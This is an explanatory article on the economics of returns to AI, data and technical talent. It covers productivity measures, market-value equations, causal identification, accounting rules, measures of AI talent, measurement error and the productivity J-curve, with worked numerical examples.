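# Returns to Technical Talent and AI Investment: The Evidence on Firm Productivity and Market Value

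## What it means for data, AI and technical staff to pay off

Economists have spent decades trying to measure what businesses get back from buying data systems and artificial intelligence (AI) and hiring specialists to build and run them. In their studies, technical talent means employees with specialised engineering, data or AI skills, and big data analytics means the tools and staff for storing very large data sets and using them to make decisions. "Paying off" has no settled meaning, and researchers may use it to mean higher sales, more output per worker or a higher share price. A firm can see these gains together or separately.

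The question goes back to office computers, which spread through American firms in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity growth slowed. Output per hour grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed possible explanations, including that computers were not really everywhere, since they made up only a small share of the capital stock. Productivity growth did pick up in the 1990s. Then came Hadoop, free software that spreads the storage and processing of large data sets across many machines, and after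 it deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks and became much easier to use once Google released its TensorFlow toolkit for free in November 2015. Generative AI, which produces text and code on request, reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022, and people began to echo Solow's remark. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The same article reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw the gains arriving in the latest American jobs report.

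### Four outcomes

Sales growth is the rise in a firm's revenue. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Market value is what investors will pay for the firm. The first three do not always rise together. Suppose a firm starts with 100 workers and $10 million of equipment, and then does one of three things.

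| | Start | Opens a half-size copy of itself | Doubles its equipment | Uses its data better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $20m | $30m | $24.6m | $22m |
| Workers | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Equipment | $10m | $15m | $20m | $10m |
| Sales per worker | $200,000 | $200,000 | $246,000 | $220,000 |
| Change in TFP | – | none | none | +10% |

(The figures assume constant prices, and that 1% more equipment raises output by 0.3% and 1% more labour raises it by 0.7%.)

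Opening the copy raises sales by half but leaves the firm's workers no more productive than before. Doubling the equipment raises sales per worker by 23%, but only because each worker has twice as much equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Only the firm that gets more out of the same people and machines raises its total factor productivity (TFP).

Rock's *Engineering value* (2022), a study of AI skills at publicly traded companies, cites a case of growth without productivity gains. Babina and colleagues (2020) found that firms investing in AI grew faster in sales and employment, but found little correlation between a firm's AI talent and its productivity.

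Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, split AI's effect on labour productivity into capital deepening and TFP. They asked nearly 750 corporate executives how much AI had changed their firms' revenue, employment and capital. Suppose an executive at a finance company answers that AI raised revenue by 2%, cut employment by 1% and raised capital by 1%. Labour productivity then rose by about 3% and capital per worker by about 2%. The researchers give capital a weight of 0.3 in finance, so capital deepening accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the productivity gain and TFP for the other 2.4. On average across the surveyed firms, capital deepening made up about 15% of the gain.

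That 15% probably understates how much the tools matter. Firms usually book AI subscriptions as running costs, so the capital figure leaves them out and their contribution is counted in TFP instead. Baslandze and colleagues also point out that they measure output by revenue, so their TFP rises when a firm charges more. A firm that uses AI to find out which customers will tolerate a 5% price rise can therefore raise its revenue-based TFP without selling anything extra.

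The choice of measure also matters for whole countries. In May 2026 the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* examined why American labour productivity had grown faster than TFP, which had risen only modestly. The paper added that a lasting surge is hard to recognise while it is happening, and that people did not recognise the 1990s surge until it was well under way.

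Market value can change sooner than the other outcomes. Investors pay today for profits they expect years from now, so a firm's value can jump while its output stays the same. In data for 2014 to 2017, Rock found that firms whose staff listed more AI skills on LinkedIn were worth more, but that those skills had no detectable relation to the firms' productivity in the same years. One possible reason is adjustment costs, the output a firm loses while it installs and learns to use new capital.

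### The production function

To separate what technical talent contributes from everything else a firm uses, researchers assume that output depends on inputs in a particular way and then estimate the relation across many firms. The usual form multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log Y = a + α log K + β log L + γ log T

Y is output, measured in practice as revenue or as value added (revenue minus the cost of purchased materials). K is capital, L is labour and T is technical talent. Researchers have measured T in various ways; *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value*, for instance, uses the employment of people with Hadoop and similar skills. The term a is the output that the listed inputs don't explain, so it includes TFP.

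The exponents α, β and γ are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. γ is the percentage by which output rises when technical talent rises by 1% and capital and other labour stay the same. If γ is 0.10, a firm with 1% more technical talent produces about 0.1% more.

Doubling technical talent (T) raises output by about 7%, because it multiplies output by 2 to the power 0.10, which is 1.072. Multiplying the 100% increase by 0.10 would give 10%, but that shortcut works only for small changes. Output rises by 7% whether the firm goes from 10 specialists to 20 or from 20 to 40, so each specialist added in the second doubling adds only about half as much output as each one added in the first.

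Whether 7% is a good return depends on what the specialists cost. If a firm has $200 million of value added and pays its technical staff $10 million a year, employing 1% more of them costs $100,000. With γ at 0.10, that increase is associated with $200,000 more value added, or two dollars for each dollar spent. If the firm already spent $20 million a year on technical staff, the same γ would mean that it only broke even on the next hire. This assumes that L excludes the specialists. If L includes them, γ measures what they add beyond an ordinary employee. An estimate of γ therefore shows that talent is productive, but judging whether it is worthwhile to hire more also requires knowing the cost.

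The gain may also go to workers rather than the firm. As Rock notes, in perfectly competitive markets workers earn the full value of what their skills add, so the employer keeps none of it. To profit, an employer needs something rivals lack that makes the skill worth more at that firm, such as proprietary data or a well-organised process for acting on predictions. Economists call assets that raise each other's value complementary. Estimating a single γ for all firms hides this, because it treats technical talent as having the same effect in a firm rich in data as in a firm with none. To test for complementarity, researchers add a term that multiplies talent by data, or estimate γ separately for the two kinds of firm.

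### The market-value equation

Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, write a firm's market value V as the sum of its assets, each at its own price:

V = q₁K₁ + q₂K₂ + … + qₙKₙ

Here each K is the quantity of one kind of asset, valued at what it would cost to buy, and each q is what investors pay for a dollar's worth of that asset once the firm has it installed and working. Tambe and colleagues explain why q can exceed 1 with the example of a computer on a company's loading dock. The computer produces nothing until someone installs software on it, connects it securely to the network and trains a worker to use it. Those steps often cost far more than the hardware, and a competitor would have to pay for them too, so investors value the working system above the price of the computer alone.

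A firm's Tobin's q is its market value divided by the cost of replacing its recorded assets. Accounts leave out much of what a firm has built. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, list skills, organisational structures, processes and culture among the things production needs besides capital and labour. Intangible capital means lasting assets without physical form, and digital capital is the part of it built around information technology.

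A market-value regression relates a firm's market value to its recorded assets and some measure of technical talent, and the coefficients act as estimated prices. Rock found that a dollar of recorded assets went with roughly a dollar of market value, about what the theory predicts, which is a useful check that the method works. The coefficient on talent is harder to interpret because a firm does not own its engineers and they can leave. Investors are presumably pricing the software, data and know-how that tend to be found wherever many engineers work.

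Suppose a firm has $10 billion of recorded assets and a market value of $16 billion. If its books reflect replacement cost, its Tobin's q is 1.6, which leaves a $6 billion gap to explain. The firm may own $6 billion of intangible capital that its accountants never recorded. It may face weak competition, so that investors are paying for years of expected monopoly profit, or "rents". Or investors may be wrong, and the shares will fall. If a thorough audit found that the firm had built software, trained staff and redesigned processes that would cost $4 billion to replicate, including those assets would lower q to 16/14, or about 1.14, and leave $2 billion unexplained.

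Several groups have tried to do that audit statistically. Chiu, Jagannathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Approach to Valuing Intangibles and Rents*, estimated firms' intangible assets from their past spending and treated the rest of the gap as a mixture of adjustment costs, rents and possible mispricing. Firms with a larger remainder had higher profits and markups and faced fewer competitive threats, so at least some of it looks like monopoly profit. Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, argue that intangibles and rents often cannot be treated as rival explanations. For example, a search engine's ranking software is an intangible asset that can also earn monopoly profit if nobody else can match it. In American data since 1990, Crouzet and Eberly attributed about 15% of a closely related gap to intangible capital itself and 25% to rents earned on it. With a broader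 definition of intangibles that includes firms' organisational know-how, the two together accounted for two-thirds of the gap among listed firms by 2015.

So the answer depends heavily on what counts as intangible, and also on the model. Belo, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Intangible Capital Around the World* that intangibles make up more than half of the value of listed firms across 80 economies, and more than 80% in the United States. But their model assumes that profits rise in strict proportion to capital, which rules out monopoly profit. Where such profit exists, their figure for intangibles probably includes it.

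How much a firm can produce depends on the quantity of its digital capital, K, not on the price, q, even when that price is correct. Investors may raise q while K stays the same, which makes shareholders richer without enabling the firm to produce more. Tambe and colleagues found that this happened around 2000, when q peaked with the dot-com boom.

### Which came first, the spending or the success

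Even if firms with more AI staff are more productive and more valuable, the AI spending may not be the cause. Reverse causation is at least as plausible, because successful firms have cash to spare and may spend some of it on AI. Good managers may also both run a firm well and hire data scientists early. Rock's data contain a hint of reverse causation. In most versions of his regression, a 1% increase in a firm's AI skills was associated with $4 million to $5 million more market value. When he also controlled for the firm's market value in the previous period, the figure fell to under $2 million and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Rock reads this as a sign that more valuable firms are more likely to invest in AI, though he warns that past market value may be a poor control because it can absorb part of a real effect.

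The most common defence is firm fixed effects, a statistical control that compares each firm only with itself over time and so removes the influence of anything permanent about it, such as its industry, its founder's talent or a strong brand. Rock found that 1% more AI skills went with about $50 million of market value when he compared firms in the same industry, but only about $4 million when he compared each firm with itself. Most of the $50 million therefore reflected lasting differences between firms. Some of those differences may still be returns to earlier investment, because fixed effects also remove the advantage of a company that spent the previous decade building data systems. Rock says the method may be too conservative for this reason. Random errors in the measure of talent also matter more when only year-to-year changes count. Fixed effects also don't deal with timing. If a firm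 wins a large contract and hires ten data scientists with the proceeds, its sales and talent rise together, and the extra sales look like an effect of the hiring.

Difference-in-differences deals with timing by using an event that the firms did not choose. The researcher subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. For example, after a new AI tool appears, the average value of firms with AI staff might rise from $10 billion to $13 billion, while that of firms without AI staff rises from $8 billion to $9 billion. The estimated effect is $3 billion minus $1 billion, or $2 billion. Rock applied this design to Google's release of TensorFlow and excluded Google from the sample.

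The subtraction isolates the event's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. Parallel movement supports this assumption but can't rule out that something else affected one group at the same time as the event. The event must also not affect the comparison firms. If AI-using firms gain by taking customers from the comparison firms, those firms' losses inflate the estimate.

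An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation in investment that the researcher assumes affects the outcome only through that investment. For example, some universities might open data-science programmes for reasons unrelated to local business, making it easier for nearby firms to hire. If those firms end up with 20% more technical staff and 1% more output than similar firms elsewhere, the estimated elasticity of output with respect to technical staff is 1/20, or 0.05. Because the programmes caused the extra hiring, the firms' own success can't explain it. The method fails if the programmes also help firms in other ways, such as by training better managers or attracting richer customers, and no test on the data can fully rule that out. The estimates also become erratic when the programmes barely change hiring, because the researcher is then dividing by a number close to zero.

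## How researchers measure a firm's spending on data and AI

All of these methods need a figure for how much each firm has spent on technical talent or AI, and company accounts rarely contain one. An annual report shows sales, assets and often research spending, but neither American nor international accounting rules require a separate line for AI. Much of this spending is also never recorded as an asset. Firms record a server as an asset and spread its cost over several years, but they usually treat subscriptions and staff training as running costs and deduct them from the same year's profit.

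Baslandze and colleagues asked 183 finance chiefs how their firms would divide their AI budgets in 2026. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to spend 55% on subscriptions, services and training, 31% on developing their own systems and 13% on hardware. For smaller firms the shares were 64%, 24% and 7%. If a large firm spends $1 million on AI in these proportions, about $550,000 typically won't be recorded as an asset in its accounts. The $130,000 of hardware will be, but grouped with the firm's other computers. Whether the $310,000 of development is recorded as an asset depends on the accounting rules.

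### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, revised its rule on software that firms build or adapt for their own use. KPMG's *FASB issues ASU Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) describes the new test, under which a firm starts recording the cost as an asset once management has committed the money and the project will probably be completed. Completion does not count as probable while the software has new features that coding and testing haven't yet proved, or the firm is still substantially revising what the software must do.

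A firm that adapts an established forecasting package can therefore usually start recording an asset early. A firm inventing its own model may have to expense much of the work first, so the more original project can look like the smaller investment. Training and data conversion remain running costs in both cases. FASB also considered requiring firms to report cash spending on such software separately, but dropped the idea. The new rule applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027 (Prince and Orrell, 2025, *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance*), so it will not help studies of 2025 or 2026.

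Outside the United States, most large economies use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). In May 2025 the IASB set out to update IAS 38, its standard on intangible assets, to fit newer kinds of asset, and it has since considered AI and data resources as possible test cases. On 19 November 2026, 12 of 13 IASB members voted to start work on better disclosure and on a targeted review of which intangibles firms may record, but the board has not yet changed any rules.

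National accounts, the official statistics on a country's output and investment, follow a United Nations handbook called the System of National Accounts. Its 2008 edition treated software and databases as investment, but not the data that an organisation produces for its own use. The 2025 edition adds those data. The UN Economic and Social Council passed a resolution on the new edition, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote on 10 June 2025. The draft of the handbook's digital chapter, the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, values most data at what they cost to produce, groups AI with software, and treats most cloud computing as a running cost.

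Countries have not yet adopted the change, which the United Nations wants them to do in 2029 or 2030. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* still lists raw data among the items missing from the national accounts. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) paper, Santiago Calderón (2026) estimates what the change will add in the United States. He multiplies the pay in each occupation by the share of its work that creates lasting data, which he puts at 40% for data scientists, 10% for software developers and 90% for data entry keyers. He then scales the result up for overheads. Ten data scientists on $120,000 each would count as $480,000 of data investment before overheads. His estimate of the total is $875 billion in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997.

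This method values data at cost, so a database that nobody uses profitably counts as much as an equally expensive one that transforms a business. It also leaves out the work of analysing the data.

AI is harder to find in these statistics. In Orrell's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025), a collection of essays, Vipin Arora and David Wasshausen of the BEA explain that the agency does not treat AI as a separate type of asset. If a telecoms company pays $100 for a customer-service program with AI in it, the BEA records $100 of software investment and cannot say how much of it was for AI. If a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, the BEA records the $25 as a running cost.

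Spending on buildings and research is easier to measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) identifies data centres as central to the AI boom in the US national accounts, after very heavy investment in 2025. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates US investment in AI research and development at about 90 billion euros. These totals cover whole countries and industries, so researchers need other data to compare individual firms.

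### Counting the specialists

The most common approach is to count people with AI skills, on the assumption that firms hire them in rough proportion to what they spend on data, computing and other inputs to AI.

Rock measured companies' AI talent using the skills people list on LinkedIn. LinkedIn sorts about 35,000 standard skills into clusters, partly according to which ones members tend to list together, and one of these clusters covers AI. Rock added up the AI skills that each public company's staff had listed, quarter by quarter. One engineer who lists four AI skills counts as much as four engineers who list one each, and the total doesn't reflect pay or hours. Many people also leave skills off their profiles. If staff everywhere omitted half their skills, percentage comparisons between firms would hardly change, but the estimated dollar value of each listed skill would be twice as high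 as it should be. Rock therefore treats his measure as an index for ranking firms, not as a count of their skills.

Job advertisements show which skills a firm wants to hire. Burning Glass, a labour-market data company, gathered them from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites, covering an estimated 60–70% of American vacancies. Each advertisement carries standardised skill labels, so the data are easy to search, but about a third do not name the employer. Advertisements also show the hiring a firm wants to do, not the hiring it does. A firm that seeks ten machine-learning engineers and finds none therefore appears to invest heavily, while a firm that already has the specialists it needs, and keeps them, appears to invest nothing.

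Résumés show who actually took the job. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used 535 million profiles from Cognism, which compiles employment records for sales teams. The profiles covered about 64% of the American workforce in 2018 and include dates and job descriptions. When one company buys another, the acquired staff count towards the buyer from then on. Because people are slow to update their résumés, the study left out the years after 2018, even though the data were collected in July 2021.

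### How Babina and colleagues identify AI workers

Researchers have to decide which skills count as AI. A list written by hand may include loosely related skills and miss new ones. Babina and colleagues instead derived theirs from job advertisements, in three steps.

They first scored about 15,000 skills. A skill's score is the share of advertisements requiring it that also mention AI, machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing, either among the required skills or in the job title. TensorFlow scores 0.9, data modelling 0.04, quantitative analysis 0.03 and Microsoft Office 0.003.

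Next they averaged the scores of all the skills in each advertisement, and counted it as an AI job if the average was above 0.1. Here are three invented advertisements:

| Skills required | Average score | AI job? |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, data modelling, Microsoft Office | 0.943 / 3 = 0.31 | Yes |
| Data modelling, quantitative analysis, Microsoft Office | 0.073 / 3 = 0.02 | No |
| TensorFlow and nine skills that score 0.003 each | 0.927 / 10 = 0.09 | No |

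The last job probably does involve AI, but its employer's long list of requirements lowered the average. Babina and colleagues got similar results with cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15, and with no cut-off, so cases like this do not seem to drive their findings.

Finally, they searched the résumés for 67 of the highest-scoring terms. An employee counts as an AI worker in a given year if one of the terms appears in the job title or description, in a patent from that year or the next two, or in a publication or award from that year or the next. For example, a firm with 400 employees might have a "senior machine learning developer", an employee who builds chatbots with TensorFlow, and a payroll manager who uses an AI tool that the firm bought. Only the first two count as AI workers, so they make up 0.5% of the firm's staff.

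By this measure, AI workers rose from 0.04% of public companies' American employees in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, the share did not change at the median firm but rose by 2.22 percentage points at the 99th percentile, so any result from these data depends heavily on a minority of firms.

Repeating this scoring today would require care because employers now mention AI in advertisements for all sorts of jobs. If 15% of the advertisements asking for Microsoft Office also asked for familiarity with AI, Office would score 0.15, and an advertisement that asked only for Office would count as an AI job. Babina and colleagues checked for this problem in their data by removing general programming and statistics skills, which made little difference.

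Babina and colleagues also compared their two measures, the AI share of résumés and the AI share of advertisements. Across firms, the rank correlation between them was 0.27 in 2010 and 0.48 in 2018, where 1 would mean that both measures put firms in exactly the same order. The figures are higher after adjusting for industry, size and location (0.65 in 2010 and 0.50 in 2018). Babina and colleagues call the measures highly correlated, but two researchers who used different measures would often disagree about which firms were investing most.

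### Software, surveys, patents, filings and finance chiefs

Some market-research companies sell records of the software that firms have installed. Researchers can use these records to find firms that buy analytics tools without hiring specialists. The records usually don't show how many people use a program or how well, and they miss much of the software that firms build themselves. In Orrell's collection, Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School adds that AI software is especially hard to track because so much of it is free. Meta, for example, lets companies use its Llama language models without charge. Websites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, show how often people copy a program, but copying is weak evidence that a business relies on it. Cloud computing bills are hard for outsiders to see and hard to convert into amounts of computing.

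Government surveys can reach small and private firms that publish no accounts. The US Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics added AI questions to the Bureau's business survey starting in 2019. Most such surveys ask whether a firm uses AI, so a firm where one person tries a chatbot may give the same answer as a firm that has rebuilt its warehouses around AI forecasts. According to Tambe, occupational statistics have a related weakness. They miss retraining, which is often the largest cost of a change in information technology, because accountants who are retrained to work with AI keep the same job titles.

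Researchers train algorithms to pick out patents that describe AI inventions. Patents are public and dated, and go back decades, but they are better for finding firms that invent AI than firms that use it. A retailer that manages its stockrooms with purchased forecasting software has nothing to patent, and Tambe notes that even star software engineers rarely have a reliable patent record.

Researchers can easily count mentions of AI in annual reports and earnings calls, which cover every listed company and appear quickly. But managers choose the words knowing that investors will read or hear them.

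Only finance chiefs can readily put a dollar figure on a firm's whole AI budget, including the subscriptions and training that other measures miss. The median firm that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, while the average was $8.3 million, because a few firms spend far more than the rest. A regression using raw dollars would mostly reflect those few firms. The answers also depend on what each respondent counts as AI spending, such as whether to include an AI assistant bundled with office software. Spending figures leave out free tools, and a single year's budget is a poor guide to what a firm has built up over ten years.

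### What random error does to an estimate

All of these measures contain errors. Suppose that for technical talent the errors are random, so that some firms look richer in talent than they are and others poorer, with no pattern. It might seem that the errors would cancel out, but they shrink the estimated effect towards zero. Economists call this attenuation. In a regression with one explanatory variable:

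estimated elasticity = true elasticity × (real variation ÷ (real variation + noise))

Suppose the true elasticity of output with respect to technical talent is 0.10, and half of the variation in measured talent is noise. When one firm appears to have 20% more talent than another, the true difference averages only 10%, so its output is on average 1% higher. Dividing 1% by 20% gives an estimated elasticity of 0.05, half the true figure. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

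About half of the variation in measures based on résumés or job advertisements could be noise. In 2018 the correlation between the two was 0.48. If they were equally noisy measures of the same thing, with unrelated errors, that correlation would roughly equal the share of variation that is real. This is only a rough guide, because Babina and colleagues calculated rank correlations, and advertisements measure new demand while résumés measure existing staff.

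Firm fixed effects usually make attenuation worse. A firm with many data scientists one year tends to have many the next, so most of the real variation is lasting differences between firms, which fixed effects remove. Much of the noise changes from year to year, so fixed effects don't remove it.

In the example with 100 units of real variation and 100 of noise, 80 of the real units might be lasting differences between firms. So might 50 of the noise units, if the staff of some firms never update their profiles. Fixed effects would then leave 20 units of real variation and 50 of noise, and the estimate would be 0.10 × 20/70, or about 0.03. A similar effect of noise may explain part of the sharp drop in Rock's estimate when he compared each firm with itself. The true effect on productivity may also be positive even when a fixed-effects study finds none.

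Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing years that are further apart, as Babina and colleagues did with 2010 and 2018, because real changes in staffing have more time to build up while the noise stays about the same size. They can also use one noisy measure to correct another. In the example, firms whose advertisements suggest 20% more talent really have about 10% more, and their output is 1% higher. Errors in résumés are unrelated to errors in advertisements, so these firms' résumés will show about 10% more talent on average. Dividing 1% by 10% gives the true elasticity of 0.10. This correction fails if both measures share an error, for instance if firms in some industries describe ordinary statistics as machine learning in advertisements and their staff do the same on résumés.

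### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors related to a firm's type or performance can bias an estimate in either direction. LinkedIn covers almost all American software engineers, but it covers small companies, manual workers and people without degrees less well. Rock corrects for this with official statistics on how many people work in each occupation, and compares firms within the same industry. Those steps don't correct errors caused by changes within a firm. As Rock notes, people looking for work are more likely to update their profiles. If a struggling company announces layoffs, its engineers may rush to list their AI skills, and the company's apparent AI talent will jump just as its sales and share price fall, which could make AI look harmful in a regression.

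Firms that buy AI from vendors cause a different error, because they may employ no specialists and so be counted as firms without AI. Suppose that firms with AI staff gain 3% in productivity and firms that buy AI gain 2%. If half of the firms without AI staff are buyers and the rest gain nothing, the comparison group gains 1% on average, and the study reports an effect of 2% instead of 3%. Babina and colleagues checked for this error by also counting the use of outside AI software, such as the virtual assistant Amelia, and got very similar results, but their data end in 2018. Firms now expect to put more than half of their AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training, so a count of specialists probably misses much more of the spending than it did then.

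Some companies also claim to use AI when they don't, a practice often called "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for misleading statements about their use of AI. Exaggeration short of fraud is probably much more common, though nobody knows how common.

False claims about AI affect a study differently depending on the outcome it measures. Suppose that half of the companies whose annual reports praise their AI have none. In a productivity study, those companies gain nothing from AI and roughly halve its estimated effect. In a study of market value, investors may believe the claims and bid up the companies' shares. The estimate then shows what investors pay for talk about AI, which may differ considerably from what AI is worth. A researcher can check the claims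 against employees' résumés, but an honest company that buys all its AI from vendors would also fail that check.

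## Why returns can arrive late or go unrecorded

A researcher with a complete record of a firm's spending on data and AI could still find no return. The study may end before the gains arrive, or the spending may have built something that neither the firm's accounts nor official statistics include. Economists developed both explanations while trying to account for the Solow paradox, and they took the idea of a long delay from the history of electric power.

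### Electric motors and steam engines

In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners therefore placed machines according to how much power they needed, not the order of the work. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel, but the factory ran much as before.

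The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then build cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and repair one line without stopping the others. To do this, they had to abandon usable buildings, and engineers had to learn to design new ones. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until around 1920.

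Manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that followed. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge partly to electrification and partly to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had stopped with the First World War, which made labour expensive and gave employers a new reason to reorganise. Electrification shows that a delay of 40 years is possible, but it may not explain all of the eventual rise in productivity.

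A new technology can also have little effect because there isn't much of it yet. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with steam. Between 1760 and 1800, the steam industry's output was about 0.2% of GDP, and income from owning steam engines was about 0.1%. Productivity in making the engines grew by about 3% a year, and the amount of steam capital by 4%. Multiplying productivity growth by the output share and capital growth by the income share gives a contribution to growth of only 0.01 percentage points a year. By 1830–60, as the railways spread, the contribution had reached 0.29 points.

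### A firm that retrains its staff

Suppose a firm produces 100 a year. For three years it diverts 5 a year into retraining its staff and redesigning how they work. It then earns 15%, or 2.25 a year, on the 15 it has built.

| | Before | Years 1–3 | Year 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 102.25 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Full output | 100 | 100 | 102.25 |
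| Change in recorded capital | – | none | none |
| Recorded TFP, compared with the start | – | −5% | +2.25% |

In the first three years, the firm produces as much as ever, but a twentieth of its output is know-how, which nobody records. From year 4 it produces 2.25% more than before the project because it has more capital. A study of the first three years would therefore conclude that the project cut productivity by 5%, and a study comparing year 3 with year 4 would find a jump of 7.6%. If 15% is the normal return on this kind of investment, the firm's true TFP never changes, and the whole gain is capital deepening from unrecorded capital.

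The firm needs nearly seven years of higher output to make up for the 15 it gave up, so its total recorded output doesn't catch up until year 10. That is optimistic, because trained people leave and processes go out of date. If a tenth of the know-how disappears each year, the firm has to keep spending 1.5 a year to replace it. Recorded output then settles at 100.75, and making up the 15 takes 20 years.

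### The J-curve equation

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. The name describes the path of measured productivity, which falls after firms adopt a new technology and then rises above its starting level. In their 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve*, the main equation gives the error in recorded TFP growth:

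true TFP growth − recorded TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g(I) − g(K))

The sum runs over kinds of investment, such as software and computer hardware. For each kind, z is the market price of a unit and I is the number of units that firms buy, so zI/Y is recorded spending as a share of output. λ is the value of a unit once a firm has it working, so λ/z is q in the market-value equation, and λ/z − 1 is the hidden investment per recorded dollar. If every dollar of software comes with $9 of training and redesign, λ/z is 10 and λ/z − 1 is 9.

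The last term compares the growth rate of investment, g(I), with the growth rate of the capital stock, g(K). Growth in hidden investment makes recorded productivity growth too low because that investment is unmeasured output, while growth in the hidden capital stock makes it too high because that stock is an unmeasured input.

Suppose software spending is 2% of output and λ/z is 10. If software investment grows 8% a year and the stock of software grows 5%, recorded TFP growth is too low by (10 − 1) × 2% × (8% − 5%), or 0.54 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 3% while the stock still grows 5%, recorded TFP growth is too high by 0.36 percentage points a year. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate, even if firms still spend heavily on training.

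### Hidden investment and real disruption

Nothing went wrong in the worked example, but real installations often have problems, and the output a firm loses as a result is an adjustment cost. The J-curve model allows for both causes, but λ combines them, so the equation can't show how much of a dip comes from each.

Two factories with 1,000 workers each could both produce 5% less than usual for different reasons. In the first, 50 workers are away on training courses and the other 950 work normally. In the second, everyone is at work but a new control system keeps stopping the line.

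A firm's profits fall by the same amount whether it loses money to stoppages or spends the same sum on training, because accountants treat training as a running cost. Inventories distinguish the two better, since stoppages leave half-finished goods piled up between machines and training courses don't. McElheran and colleagues report such a build-up in American factories that adopted AI, in an abstract for the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session.

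Market value reflects expected profits, so it should hold up in the first factory if investors know about the training and expect it to raise later profits. The second factory is harder to predict. If any rival would face the same stoppages, investors may value the working system enough that the shares don't fall. If the firm botched the installation, investors lose the profit and get nothing in return. Share prices are therefore more useful for distinguishing useful spending from waste than for distinguishing training from disruption.

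### Computers in the 1980s and 1990s

If gains build up slowly, measured returns should be larger over longer periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. According to a 2000 draft of the paper, they subtracted the growth in ordinary capital and labour, each weighted by its cost as a share of output, from each firm's growth in value added. They then compared the remainder with the growth in the firm's computers, first over one year and then over longer periods.

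Computers added about as much to output as they cost over one year, but their contribution was up to five times greater over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the increase to firms reorganising around the computers during those years. Their draft cites Diewert and Smith's study of a wholesaler that installed a computerised inventory system and changed how it handled stock. Its TFP grew by more than 9% a quarter. The firm needed far less stock of each product, but it used the savings to carry more products, so its total inventory barely changed and didn't show the improvement.

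Random error in the computer figures could produce a similar pattern without any delay, because it pulls estimates toward zero less over longer periods. Suppose one-year changes contain 25 units of real variation and 100 of noise, and seven-year changes contain 175 of real variation and the same 100 of noise. The error would shrink the one-year estimate to 20% of the true effect and the seven-year estimate to 64%, so the estimate would more than triple even if computers had their full effect immediately.

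The noise would have to be large to produce this pattern, and it would change conclusions about when returns arrive more than conclusions about their size. If noise explains the pattern, the true return was high from the first year. A return several times the cost of the computers would still need explaining, since firms should have kept buying computers until it fell. Unrecorded spending on reorganisation is a plausible explanation, and so is the possibility that fast-growing firms bought more computers.

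### Software and research spending

To apply the J-curve equation to research and development (R&D), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's 2018 draft estimated λ/z from the market values of listed American companies between 1961 and 2017. Each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on the controls. The hidden assets were therefore large, but they barely affected TFP growth. Firms had been increasing their R&D steadily for decades, so hidden output and hidden input nearly cancelled out.

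Software was different because investment in it kept growing faster than investment overall. The researchers had no comparable firm-level data for software, so they assumed that λ/z was 10, based on the 2002 study *Intangible Assets*, which had found roughly $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, give or take about $4. On that assumption, TFP at the start of 2017 was 18.2% above the official level. A similar correction for computer hardware added 4.4%.

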